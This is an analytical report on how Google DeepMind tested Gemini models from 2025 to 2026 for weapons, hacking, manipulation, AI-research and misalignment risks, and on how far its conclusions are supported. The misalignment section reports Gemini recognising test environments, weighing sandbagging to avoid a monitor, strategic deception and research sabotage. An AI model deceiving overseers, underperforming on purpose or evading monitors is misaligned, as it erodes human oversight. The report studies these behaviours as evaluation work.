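If a model scores below experts, its developer has a natural reason to rule out danger, but Google DeepMind no longer clearly had that reason on these tests. High scores alone do not show that a model is dangerous, but Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* gives more weight to beating experts on the virology test, which is difficult and focuses on practical know-how. If the report had included the expert scores, readers could have seen how heavily Google DeepMind relied on specialists' reading of Gemini 2.5 Pro's open-ended answers to find that the model was below the critical level.

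None of the three companies gave an example question or full details of elicitation, and none stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind, for example, reported that its model did not reach the CBRN alert threshold but did not publish the threshold, so readers cannot tell what result would have reached it.

The comparison has limits. STREAM came out after the three reports, so the companies could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though all three authors then discussed it. The comparison left out red teaming. Its scores measure how well a company described its tests, which may differ from how good the tests were.

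Reed and colleagues sent each company's safety team a summary of its assessment and considered any objections before finalising the scores. In the Deep Think card, Google says it withheld details of its threat models to prevent misuse. This is reasonable, because a good account of how an attack might succeed could help an attacker. But that reason does not apply to expert scores, which the makers of the benchmarks and other researchers had already published. For more sensitive material, Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the dangerous parts of an example question, and letting an independent party see the full elicitation details and vouch for them publicly.

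## November 2025 to summer 2026: testing Gemini for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

The November 2025 Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro was still the only one on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in late July 2026, so it is the main public source on how Google tested Gemini for weapons risks before the AI responsibility team moved. Google published far less detail about later models, although one of them set off a CBRN alert in August 2026.

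### From attack scenarios to a threshold

Testing starts with threat modelling, or working out how a model could plausibly contribute to an attack. Google DeepMind chose scenarios for Gemini 3 Pro using published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists' judgement. Staff prioritised the scenarios by estimating how much harm each could cause. The company calls these estimates highly uncertain because there is little historical data. Rough estimates can still rank scenarios usefully if they are all wrong in the same direction, but they are less reliable for deciding whether a particular harm is "severe", and the critical level depends on that decision.

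The critical level concerns uplift in these scenarios, so testers need to specify who the attacker is, what stages the attack involves and how far the attacker would get at each stage without AI.

After first assessing a new frontier model, Google DeepMind assesses later versions only if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better. Staff check for such changes with automated benchmarks of general skills such as coding and reasoning. If they find none, Google can rely on an older model's CBRN tests to release the new version, as it did at least twice in 2026.

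Google DeepMind also applies safeguards if it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a critical level, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

### What testers found in Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice scores rose significantly on LAB-Bench. The gain over Deep Think was especially notable on the Cloning Scenarios, which are questions about laboratory work with DNA. There was no statistically significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind again compared the scores with those of earlier Gemini models and gave no scores for human experts. Reed and colleagues had criticised the same omission in the company's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

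Gemini's answers to open-ended questions were generally accurate, but they added little to what was already on the web. They also consistently lacked the detail that an attacker with low to medium resources would need to act on them. Google DeepMind found some uplift, mostly in time saved, and judged it too small to cause severe additional harm. It does not say who or how many people marked the answers, or how they settled disagreements.

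Expert red teaming produced similar results, except on nuclear risk. In the biological, chemical and radiological scenarios, the model mainly saved time by summarising public information, and its answers lacked correct multi-step routes or enough detail to follow. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little new information.

Google DeepMind describes its elicitation in much less detail for CBRN than for hacking. For the hacking tests, it lists the software tools, the number of attempts and what happened when the model made an error. For CBRN red teaming, it does not give the number of experts, the length of the sessions or the tools the model could use, although it had disclosed that fifteen experts tested Deep Think. It also does not say whether the tested version would still refuse dangerous requests. If the model did refuse some, the "minimal uplift"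 finding may partly reflect its safeguards, whereas the critical level concerns what a model can do without them.

Besides running the automated checks for sandbagging, Google DeepMind staff read transcripts from the AI research and misalignment tests by hand. They found cases in which Gemini 3 Pro recognised that its environment was artificial. The company does not report a similar reading of the CBRN transcripts.

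Outside groups tested an earlier, similar version of Gemini 3 Pro using methods they chose themselves. For chemical and biological risks, they ran scenario-based red-team exercises. They found that the model might save time for people with technical training but gave others minimal help and sometimes hindered them. A beginner may be worse off using the model if they cannot spot its wrong answers. These findings support the worry that experts' sessions with the model overstate how much it could help a beginner.

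For radiological and nuclear risks, outside testers rated the model's potential for misuse as moderate, the second of four grades from minimal to catastrophic. They also thought its answers were not complete and actionable enough to provide significant uplift. Google DeepMind calls this consistent with its own finding of minimal uplift. The two findings may well be consistent, since potential for misuse and uplift compared with the web are different measures, but the company does not explain how it compared them. It also does not name the outside groups.

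### How the nuclear result stayed below the alert threshold

Of the four red-team results, the nuclear one came closest to a warning. Gemini 3 Pro's nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable, which its answers in the other areas often were not. But they were not novel, so the result depended heavily on the comparison with each stage's summary of what is on the web. If an attacker could have found the same information anyway, the model contributed little uplift, and without enough uplift there is no additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind combined this with the other evidence and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither the critical level nor the alert threshold.

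Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups attempt an attack each year and each has a one in 1,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is then 0.01 a year. A model that only repeats public information leaves each group's chance unchanged, but if two more groups try because it saves them time, the expected number rises to 0.012, an increase of a fifth. Whether that counts as additional harm on a severe scale depends on how many people a successful attack would kill and where Google DeepMind sets its unpublished limit. Google DeepMind's conclusion that saving time is not enough is reasonable if attackers usually fail for other reasons, such as a lack of materials or practical skill.

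The baseline is harder to defend because information can be on the web without being easy for a person with few resources to find, recognise and put together. A specialist who summarises what is available online knows where to look, so the summary may include information that the attacker would not have found. In that case the test understates uplift, although the specialist's skill in questioning the model may cause it to overstate uplift. Google DeepMind does not report having beginners search the web for these scenarios, which would have helped to show which error was larger.

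Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on some biology questions and about as well on virology, yet only Deep Think had set off a CBRN alert. In between, Google DeepMind had adopted version 3.0 of the Framework, which it considers "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It also says later analysis confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the critical level.

Both points may be right. Exam scores are weak evidence of danger, and it makes sense to judge a model by the harm it would add. But Google DeepMind did not publish the later analysis or the old and new alert thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from better evidence and how much from a looser rule. Applying both versions of the Framework to Gemini 3 Pro would have shown how much each contributed.

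### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.7 Flash

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists more than a dozen Gemini cards dated between November 2025 and August 2026, many for small, image or audio models. These five show how CBRN testing and reporting changed.

| Model | Card | CBRN testing reported | CBRN result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Full evaluation | Below the alert threshold |
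| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Full evaluation, mainly in Deep Think mode | Below the alert threshold |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | None; relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unlikely to reach the critical level |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | None; relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unlikely to reach the critical level |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | New evaluation, including expert red teaming | Alert threshold reached; tracked and critical levels not reached |

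Google DeepMind used stronger wording for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 3 Pro, which had given "accurate and occasionally actionable" information. According to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the new model in Deep Think mode could provide "highly accurate and actionable" information, but still did not offer sufficiently new or complete instructions for the critical stages of an attack. The finding therefore depended more than before on a few missing steps, and less on the model being weak in general.

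Google DeepMind reported that finding in one row of a table, with no multiple-choice scores, no separate results for the four kinds of weapon, and nothing on outside CBRN testing. It referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail, but that report has no results on how an expert fared with the newer model. The commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* called the card "thin". The tests did cover Deep Think mode, so Google DeepMind is less likely to have missed abilities that appear only when the model reasons for longer.

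In the same card, Google DeepMind dropped the cautious wording of the *Gemini 2.5* report. The company again said it "can assume" the next regular tests will come in time if a result is below the alert threshold.

Google relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results for the next five months. The Flash models are faster and cheaper than the Pro models, and a July headline in The Decoder described the next Pro model as "lost in training" (*Google ships three new Gemini Flash models*). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) says the earlier results still applied because Gemini 3.1 Pro was still the most generally capable model and Gemini 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new abilities in the areas that the Framework covers. Google DeepMind did more hacking tests, because earlier models had reached the alert threshold for hacking, but reported no new CBRN tests.

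Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the July model card, makes the same argument, although the newer model was far ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at some kinds of work. It scored 49% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12%. Google DeepMind could be right that the gain did not carry over to weapons, because a model that is better at programming is not necessarily better at explaining chemistry.

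The argument is weaker for models that act as agents. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google, warns that agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools for tasks ranging from planning experiments to automating laboratory work. A model's skill with software could help such a project even if its answers to biology questions had not improved. The CBRN tests that Google DeepMind described for Gemini 3 Pro would probably miss this kind of help because they consisted of questions and conversations.

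Relying on February's tests also left a gap in how the new rules were applied. Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro before the tracked capability level for CBRN existed, and the model cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash mention only critical levels.

### The August alert

Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released on 13 August 2026, was the first model since Deep Think for which Google DeepMind reported a CBRN alert. *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) presented it as a "workhorse" for coding and agents. The model was inexpensive, at $0.75 per million input tokens (short pieces of text).

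Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), reports that expert red teaming showed a modest uplift over the web on average. In both scenarios tested, however, some experts obtained accurate, actionable information for the whole course of an attack. Google DeepMind decided that this was enough for an alert but not for the critical level, because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

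The first of those reasons depends on how testers combine scores. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten experts rate the model's help from 0 to 10. Eight give it 2 and two give it 9, so the average is 3.4. The average is a fair estimate of how much help a typical user would get. The two high scores matter more if those experts could pass on their method, because a beginner might then copy their prompts. Google DeepMind used the high scores to raise the alert and the average to help rule out the critical level, which is a defensible way to treat an early warning.

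The need for steering is better evidence that a beginner would struggle. But the critical level also covers people with medium resources, and some of them might know a trained chemist or biologist. The finding is more reassuring if the steering took a lot of expertise, but Google does not state in the card how much it took.

Google DeepMind also ruled out the tracked level "with reasonable confidence", saying that the model lacked the expert knowledge and practical depth to complete "priority harm journeys". This appears to conflict with the finding that some experts had obtained actionable information for an entire attack in both scenarios. The two levels may involve different scenarios, or one finding may describe the model's usual performance and the other its best. The card doesn't give enough detail to tell.

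The alert worked in one respect, because Google DeepMind judged that it came before the model reached the critical level. Deep Think's alert had come when the company could no longer rule that level out. But Google built Gemini 3.7 Flash on Gemini 3.6 Flash, which it had released only about three weeks earlier without reporting any new CBRN tests. The newer model may have improved sharply, or the older one may already have been close to the threshold. The testers may also have become better at drawing information out. Running the same red-team exercise on Gemini 3.6 Flash could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

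The card reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 82.1% on LABBench2, a test of biology research tasks, up from 76.1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The gain does not measure weapons risk, but it might justify reassessing that risk. Google DeepMind listed the score among the model's general abilities and put no scores in the CBRN rows. It said a full Framework report would follow "shortly".

### Safeguards and the bioresilience statement

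Google DeepMind kept CBRN safeguards on all these models, including those below the alert threshold. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rule was to block answers that would give concrete help with an attack and allow those that were abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. This rule follows the logic of the uplift tests and has the same weakness, since a collection of individually harmless answers may save an attacker a lot of work. The company strengthened its CBRN safeguards against jailbreaks for Gemini 3.6 Flash and updated them again for Gemini 3.7 Flash. It did not publish how often people could still get past them.

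On 16 July 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery company, described a wider programme in Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026). They said their safety process starts with threat modelling, followed by evaluations, safeguards and monitoring after release. In-house biologists, security experts and outside partners take part in the testing. The companies reported more than 15 partnerships over the previous year with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups, but gave no test results.

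They also promised to give trusted researchers access to Google DeepMind's latest systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) says Google is betting that the models that could create biological risks can also help prevent them. Much of the knowledge a vaccine designer needs would also help an attacker, so strict refusals would make the models less useful for this work. Giving access to selected people is sensible as long as Google checks who they are and what they do with the models. The statement does not describe how Google chooses them.

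Google DeepMind is also trying to adapt SynthID, its method for putting hidden marks in AI-generated content, to biological sequences. Companies that make DNA to order could then look for the mark and examine potentially risky designs more closely, even if the model had failed to refuse the request. The method would help only when the sequence came from a model that adds the mark and the customer ordered from a company that checks for it.

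### Measuring uplift with people

Even very good red teaming does not show what a beginner would achieve in practice. SecureBio, the organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, says in its *2025 in Review* that the relationship between benchmark scores and real-world risk is an open question. Hong and colleagues studied that question through a trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Google DeepMind almost certainly considered this trial when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. Panoplia Laboratories hosts the trial's documents, the Frontier Model Forum helped pay for it, and participants used Gemini 2.5 models.

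Most of the 153 novices were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had short training in safety and in using AI, but not in the laboratory methods. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that would normally catch dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

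Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial could detect only a large effect on the main outcome. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of showing it.

The other results point to a modest benefit. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though the difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible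 range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62. That range makes a very large average effect unlikely for these models and users, but it does not rule out an effect that would matter in a weapons scenario.

The transcripts help explain the gap between exam scores and laboratory work. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences or materials, and beginners had trouble getting accurate answers. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, belief that AI was helpful fell among people who had it and rose among those who didn't.

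Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. They supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project. Both could make the trial easier than a real attack. But a more practised AI user might have got better answers, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

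The trial used older Gemini models, as Google DeepMind acknowledged, so it could not directly measure how much Gemini 3 Pro helps anyone. Yet the company's overall conclusion listed the trial among the results that did not show dangerous uplift from Gemini 3 Pro. The trial also had ties to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum had a representative on its advisory board, and the researchers thanked three Google DeepMind employees for help with its design and operation. The researchers say the funders had no authority over the design. Their preregistered plan and the blind assessment also help protect against a result biased in the industry's favor.

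In July 2026, Amazon researchers and weapons specialists at Nemesys Insights proposed a fixed rule for deciding when uplift is large enough to matter (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). They first define who counts as a non-expert and what an attack must involve, including an aim of at least 100 casualties. They then compare plans that people write with and without an AI model. Some participants use the model from the start, which shows whether it helps them create a plan. Others write a plan using only the internet and revise it with the model the next day, which shows whether it helps them improve one. Experts score the plans without knowing which involved AI.

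The model provides "material uplift" if at least one measure shows a large enough difference both when people create plans and when they revise them. The difference must be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and it must be at least 10% of the measure's range. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a rise in the estimated chance of success from 20% to 28% would be too small, even if it were statistically significant. A rise to 31% would be large enough.

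The researchers tried the method on an unreleased model, with 527 participants divided among the four kinds of weapon. The model often gave expert-quality instructions for all four, but it provided material uplift only for radiological weapons. Before wider release, Amazon added training against that kind of help and updated its filters. When Amazon repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

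The result supports Google DeepMind's view that accurate answers do not by themselves amount to uplift. Setting the rule in advance also makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. But the 10% requirement is very demanding when the baseline chance of success is low. A rise from 2% to 8% would quadruple the expected harm and still fall short of material uplift. Because the rule requires an effect in both comparisons, a model could also greatly help people write plans from scratch without crossing the threshold. The scores are experts' predictions, since nobody carried out the plans.

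Under this approach, the finding that some experts got actionable help from Gemini 3.7 Flash would be a reason to run a larger study with beginners. Gupta and colleagues argue that red teaming can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot show whether non-experts in general benefit from it. Google DeepMind said in the Gemini 3 Pro report that it was investing in laboratory trials of uplift. Its cards for the four later models in the table report no CBRN trial with human participants.

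## Testing Gemini for cyberattack, manipulation, AI research and misalignment, up to summer 2026

Only two Gemini models had set off a CBRN alert by August 2026. Google DeepMind reported hacking alerts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Deep Think, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash. The Framework also covers harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment (the risk that a model works against the people meant to control it), but none of the models in the table set off an alert in those areas.

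| Area | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Alert. Solved 11 of 12 hard skill challenges and 0 of 13 full attacks | Alert. More capable than Gemini 3 Pro, no scores given | Alert. No scores given |
| Harmful manipulation | At most 3.6 times the odds of changing a belief, compared with flashcards | Same maximum | Some influence on beliefs and behaviour, no scores given |
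| AI research | Average of 1.04, where 1 equals a human-written solution | Average of 1.27 | Can do single coding tasks but not a whole research project |
| Misalignment | 3 of 11 awareness challenges, 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Better awareness, similar stealth | Better awareness than Gemini 3.1 Pro, similar stealth |

For Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind describes the results in words in the model card, which links to a separate Framework report.

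### Cyberattack

A model reaches the critical level for hacking if it gives attackers enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind assesses this by looking at attackers' costs. For the Gemini 3 Pro assessment, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, worms (programs that spread by themselves) and espionage by states. For each attack, one or two experts estimated what each phase had cost the attacker, from scouting the target to achieving the final aim, and how much of that phase AI could foreseeably take over.

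Breaking an attack into phases matters because a model may be very good at the phases that cost little. If AI cannot help with a phase that accounts for 70% of the attack's cost, perfectly automating the rest saves at most 30%.

From these cases, Google DeepMind identified four skills that attackers need: researching a target, building hacking tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden. It and an outside partner wrote 50 challenges to test these skills, 12 of which are hard enough to suit an experienced professional. Most involve a single difficult step, such as writing a program that exploits a known flaw. The model works through a command line, can run Python code and search the web, and solves a challenge by retrieving a hidden piece of text.

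Gemini 3 Pro passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in 75 attempts. A model that succeeds on average once in 50 attempts would have about a 78% chance of passing. The score therefore shows what the model can do given many attempts, but little about how reliably it can do it. This suits a test for danger because an attacker can often try again easily, at least until a failed attempt alerts the target.

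Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 6. In two of the 11, Gemini 3 Pro used a shortcut the testers had not intended. Experts read the transcripts, decided that it could probably have solved both challenges properly, and counted them. Some of the improvement may come from better testing. Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 100, but it could take more steps in each attempt and had extra tools, including web search. Google DeepMind warns that these differences rule out a strict comparison, and says it would rather measure the newest model accurately than keep old conditions for consistency.

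That result put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the critical level because it completed none of the 13 challenges in a newer set. Each challenge simulates a whole attack, in which the model might have to scout a network, break into one machine, explore from there and then break into another.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a model gets through each stage of a four-stage attack one time in ten. With 75 attempts at any one stage, it is almost certain to succeed at least once. But it gets through all four in a row only once in 10,000 tries, so 75 attempts at the whole attack give it less than a 1% chance of success.

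A real attacker would not have to start over after every failure, since they could rerun the failed stage or do it themselves. The critical level is about how much the model helps people, and Google DeepMind accepts that automating even part of these skills can reduce the resources an attack needs. It would therefore have been useful to know how many stages Gemini 3 Pro completed in the 13 simulated attacks, but the company reported only that the model finished none of the attacks, and called the results preliminary. They are good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence of how much it would help a competent hacker.

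Outside testers found Gemini 3 Pro faster than people at certain tasks, such as using well-defined tools and basic reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). It did less well on hard tasks. Google DeepMind published no figures for the time saved.

Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro, and that it again reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. The model card gives no scores, so readers can't tell how much closer it came to the critical level. When testers accounted for the cost of running the model, it did considerably worse at hacking with Deep Think mode, in which it reasons for longer, than without it. Even a lot of extra computation in this mode did not make it more capable. Perhaps hacking depends more on trying something and seeing what happens than on long deliberation.

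Google responded to the alerts partly by testing more often. Google DeepMind ran extra hacking tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and on Gemini 3.6 Flash in July, and found that both were below the critical level.

The company also kept safeguards against hacking, as it did for CBRN. Gemini 3 Pro was allowed to analyse published security flaws and discuss how to write safer code. It could also answer general questions about attack methods if the request had no specific target and the information was easy to find online. A stricter rule would have hindered security staff, who need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Google DeepMind later strengthened the safeguards for both hacking and CBRN.

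Google restricted access to a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash trained specifically to find security flaws. According to *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026), Google was to give the model only to governments and trusted partners, through CodeMender, its agent for finding and repairing flaws, so that defenders would have a head start. One Google team used the model to find serious flaws in the company's cloud services within two hours. The model also wrote a program that exploited a flaw every time, despite standard protections.

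This is closer to the cost of a real attack than any of the challenges, although the Google team was working on its own company's systems and did not have to avoid detection. Popa and Flynn do not give a result for the specialised model against the critical level, but they do compare it with ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash, which anyone can use. With the same number of runs on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, the specialised model found 55 distinct confirmed problems and the ordinary one found 47. The gap was larger in some other tests. On V8, though, the public model already had most of the ability, so its safeguards matter at least as much as the restrictions on the specialised one.

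### Harmful manipulation

The manipulation risk is that someone uses a model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", with severe results. Google DeepMind builds on a 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues, who separate harm to a person's ability to reason freely from the harm that follows, such as financial loss, injury or damage to democracy. The Framework covers only the harm that follows, so a chatbot that constantly pressured people would not reach the critical level if it led to no serious harm of this kind.

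Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini could change people's minds in a study of 610 paid participants in the UK, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Of these, 421 discussed an assigned topic with a chatbot over several turns. The testers had told the chatbot to argue for a particular position and given it optional manipulative techniques. The other 189 participants read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position.

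To measure change in belief, the testers asked all participants to rate their opinion on a numerical scale before and after talking to the chatbot or reading the flashcards. To measure behaviour, they recorded whether participants were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition. They then compared the two groups using an odds ratio, the odds of a change in the chatbot group divided by the odds in the flashcard group.

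The highest odds ratio for belief was 3.6, for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This means that fewer than 3.6 times as many people changed their minds. If 20 out of 100 flashcard readers changed theirs, for instance, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.9, or about 47 people out of 100.

An effect of that size would be large, but Google DeepMind said the results for Gemini 3 Pro were not close to the alert threshold, which it did not give in the report. Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures, and there was no statistically significant difference between it and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a few hundred participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the two models.

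The comparison with flashcards also leaves the cause of the effect unclear. A chatbot may do better than flashcards simply because it can hold a conversation and answer objections. The chatbot was also free to use honest arguments, so the study does not separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. A third group talking to a chatbot told to use only honest arguments would have helped with both problems.

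A second test measured how often Gemini tries to manipulate people, whether or not it succeeds. Another chatbot played a user who had a decision to make, and software looked for manipulative cues in Gemini's replies, both in these conversations and in those from the human study. Gemini 3 Pro used such cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide. Google DeepMind saw no sign that this made the model more effective at manipulating people. The increase is still undesirable in a product that many people ask for advice, but it mostly concerns the kind of harm that the Framework leaves out.

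Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy, and used their own software to classify the answers. Few answers were overtly harmful, which is reassuring about how the model handles malicious requests. But the test did not measure persuasion, and effective manipulation may not look harmful.

By August 2026 Google DeepMind was more explicit about what its studies might miss. It placed Gemini 3.7 Flash below the alert threshold based on one-to-one conversations, but acknowledged that the test setting might not bring out everything the model can do and that attackers could use it on a large scale. Scale is probably the bigger concern, because a model that changes one mind in a hundred is not much of a threat in a study of 610 people but could hold millions of conversations.

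### AI research

A model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up the development of every other dangerous ability. Google DeepMind says this could make it easier for malicious groups to develop dangerous AI, give a few companies or countries too much power, and make progress too fast for governments and other institutions to keep up. It also says developers might come to depend on AI assistants that subtly interfere with their work.

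There are two critical levels, automation and acceleration. A model reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is improving AI, at roughly the same cost. It reaches the acceleration level if people have already used it to develop AI and progress has become substantially faster than in the past.

Google DeepMind tests for both with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. Each would take a human engineer several hours. The testers left out two tasks that require internet access. On each of the other five, the model had 16 attempts of two hours each.

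For most tasks, the testers counted only the best of 16 attempts. This is fair because the model can see its score as it works, so it could pick out its best solution without help. They ran 24 attempts and repeatedly drew random samples of 16 from them, which showed how much the best score depended on luck. In one task the model can't see its score, so the testers used the average instead. They put all the results on a scale where 1 equals a solution written by a human expert.

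Google DeepMind reported an average of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode. One task was to speed up a program that adapts a language model to a new use. The program originally took 300 seconds. The human solution cut this to 94 seconds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cut it to 47.

Gemini outperformed the human solutions on average, but Google DeepMind still put it below the alert threshold. Setting the threshold above human performance is reasonable because a model could excel at the benchmark and still be far from replacing a research team. The benchmark supplies a clear problem and a score to improve, while researchers have to decide which problems are worth months of work and how to interpret unclear results.

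On the acceleration level, Google DeepMind argued in the Gemini 3 Pro report that a model was unlikely to speed up AI progress meaningfully as long as its RE-Bench performance "remains low". An average of 1.27 is low only compared with an unpublished threshold. A model can also make researchers faster without replacing them. Google DeepMind recognises this by having separate levels for acceleration and automation, but it ruled out acceleration for Gemini 3 Pro because the model was below the alert threshold for automation. The report contains no records of how quickly Google's own researchers work with and without Gemini, which would be more direct evidence.

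Relying on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results for the next two Flash models is also harder to defend here than for CBRN. In July, Google DeepMind stated that Gemini 3.6 Flash had made no material gains in the Framework's areas. But in the same model card it reported a score of 63.9% on MLE-Bench, 1.5 times Gemini 3.1 Pro's 42.6%. MLE-Bench tests machine-learning engineering, which is closely related to AI research. The benchmark may be too easy to reveal much about research ability, but the result was surely a reason to run RE-Bench again, and the card has no new RE-Bench score.

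Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3.7 Flash in August and found that it could complete individual coding tasks but needed people to connect them into a research project. This finding bears much more directly on what the automation level describes than a RE-Bench average does, though the company did not explain in the card how it tested this.

### Misalignment

In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind treated misalignment as an exploratory area, with no fixed rule on how much risk was acceptable. Its approach comes from Phuong and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that a model could cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or people's decisions. They thought this would require both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a very skilled human, so a model that lacked either could not do severe harm in these ways, whatever its aims. This argument is attractive because testers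 can measure what a model can do more easily than what it would do in a situation they have not thought of.

In the awareness tests, a model must work out facts about itself and the computer system it runs on, then use them to complete a task. In the stealth tests, it must pursue a goal without making an automated monitor suspicious. Google DeepMind gave an earlier, similar version of Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each challenge. It solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, and the company concluded that the model was below the critical levels.

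Awareness then improved quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time at three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Gemini 3.7 Flash did better still, and Google DeepMind said it could recognise a testing environment but could not get past the restrictions there. Stealth stayed about the same in both models. The argument for safety had at first relied on models lacking both awareness and stealth. It was coming to depend mainly on their lack of stealth, which Google DeepMind had measured in Gemini 3 Pro with only four challenges.

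A model that recognises tests also makes sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, a greater concern in every other area. Google DeepMind found no sandbagging in Gemini 3 Pro, but one transcript shows how hard it can be to judge. In a stealth test, the model had almost used up its allowance of suspicious actions. In its written reasoning, it considered whether to "sandbag" by giving up its secret goal and finishing only its ordinary tasks, and decided against it. The concern in that reasoning was being stopped by the monitor, not appearing too capable. In a test of dangerous knowledge, similar reasoning could lead to a misleadingly low score.

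Testers could see this because Gemini writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Google DeepMind checked this reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro, it rated 99.98% of transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's output. Readable reasoning can still be misleading, especially if training rewards a model for reasoning that looks innocent. Google DeepMind says it mostly avoided such training. It penalised long reasoning, but with minor exceptions its other rewards did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

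Outside testers examined Gemini 3 Pro's behavior as well as its capabilities. They found that it had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". They also found it more capable of sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, though it did not consistently succeed at sabotage that took many steps. Google DeepMind's experts accepted that the deception might occasionally affect people who use Gemini as an agent, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and awareness.

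That judgement was reasonable for Gemini 3 Pro but is less secure for the later models, because it depends partly on a weakness in awareness that had begun to disappear. Google DeepMind does not say in the cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash whether outsiders repeated the deception tests.

By the August assessment, Google DeepMind had added a tracked capability level for stealth and awareness. The newsletter frontierrisk called its definition "notably vague" and said it was unclear which tests would decide whether a model had reached it. According to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, Google DeepMind used the stealth and awareness tests to conclude that the model had not reached the level, but the card does not include the scores that would have counted as reaching it.

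### Which teams run these tests

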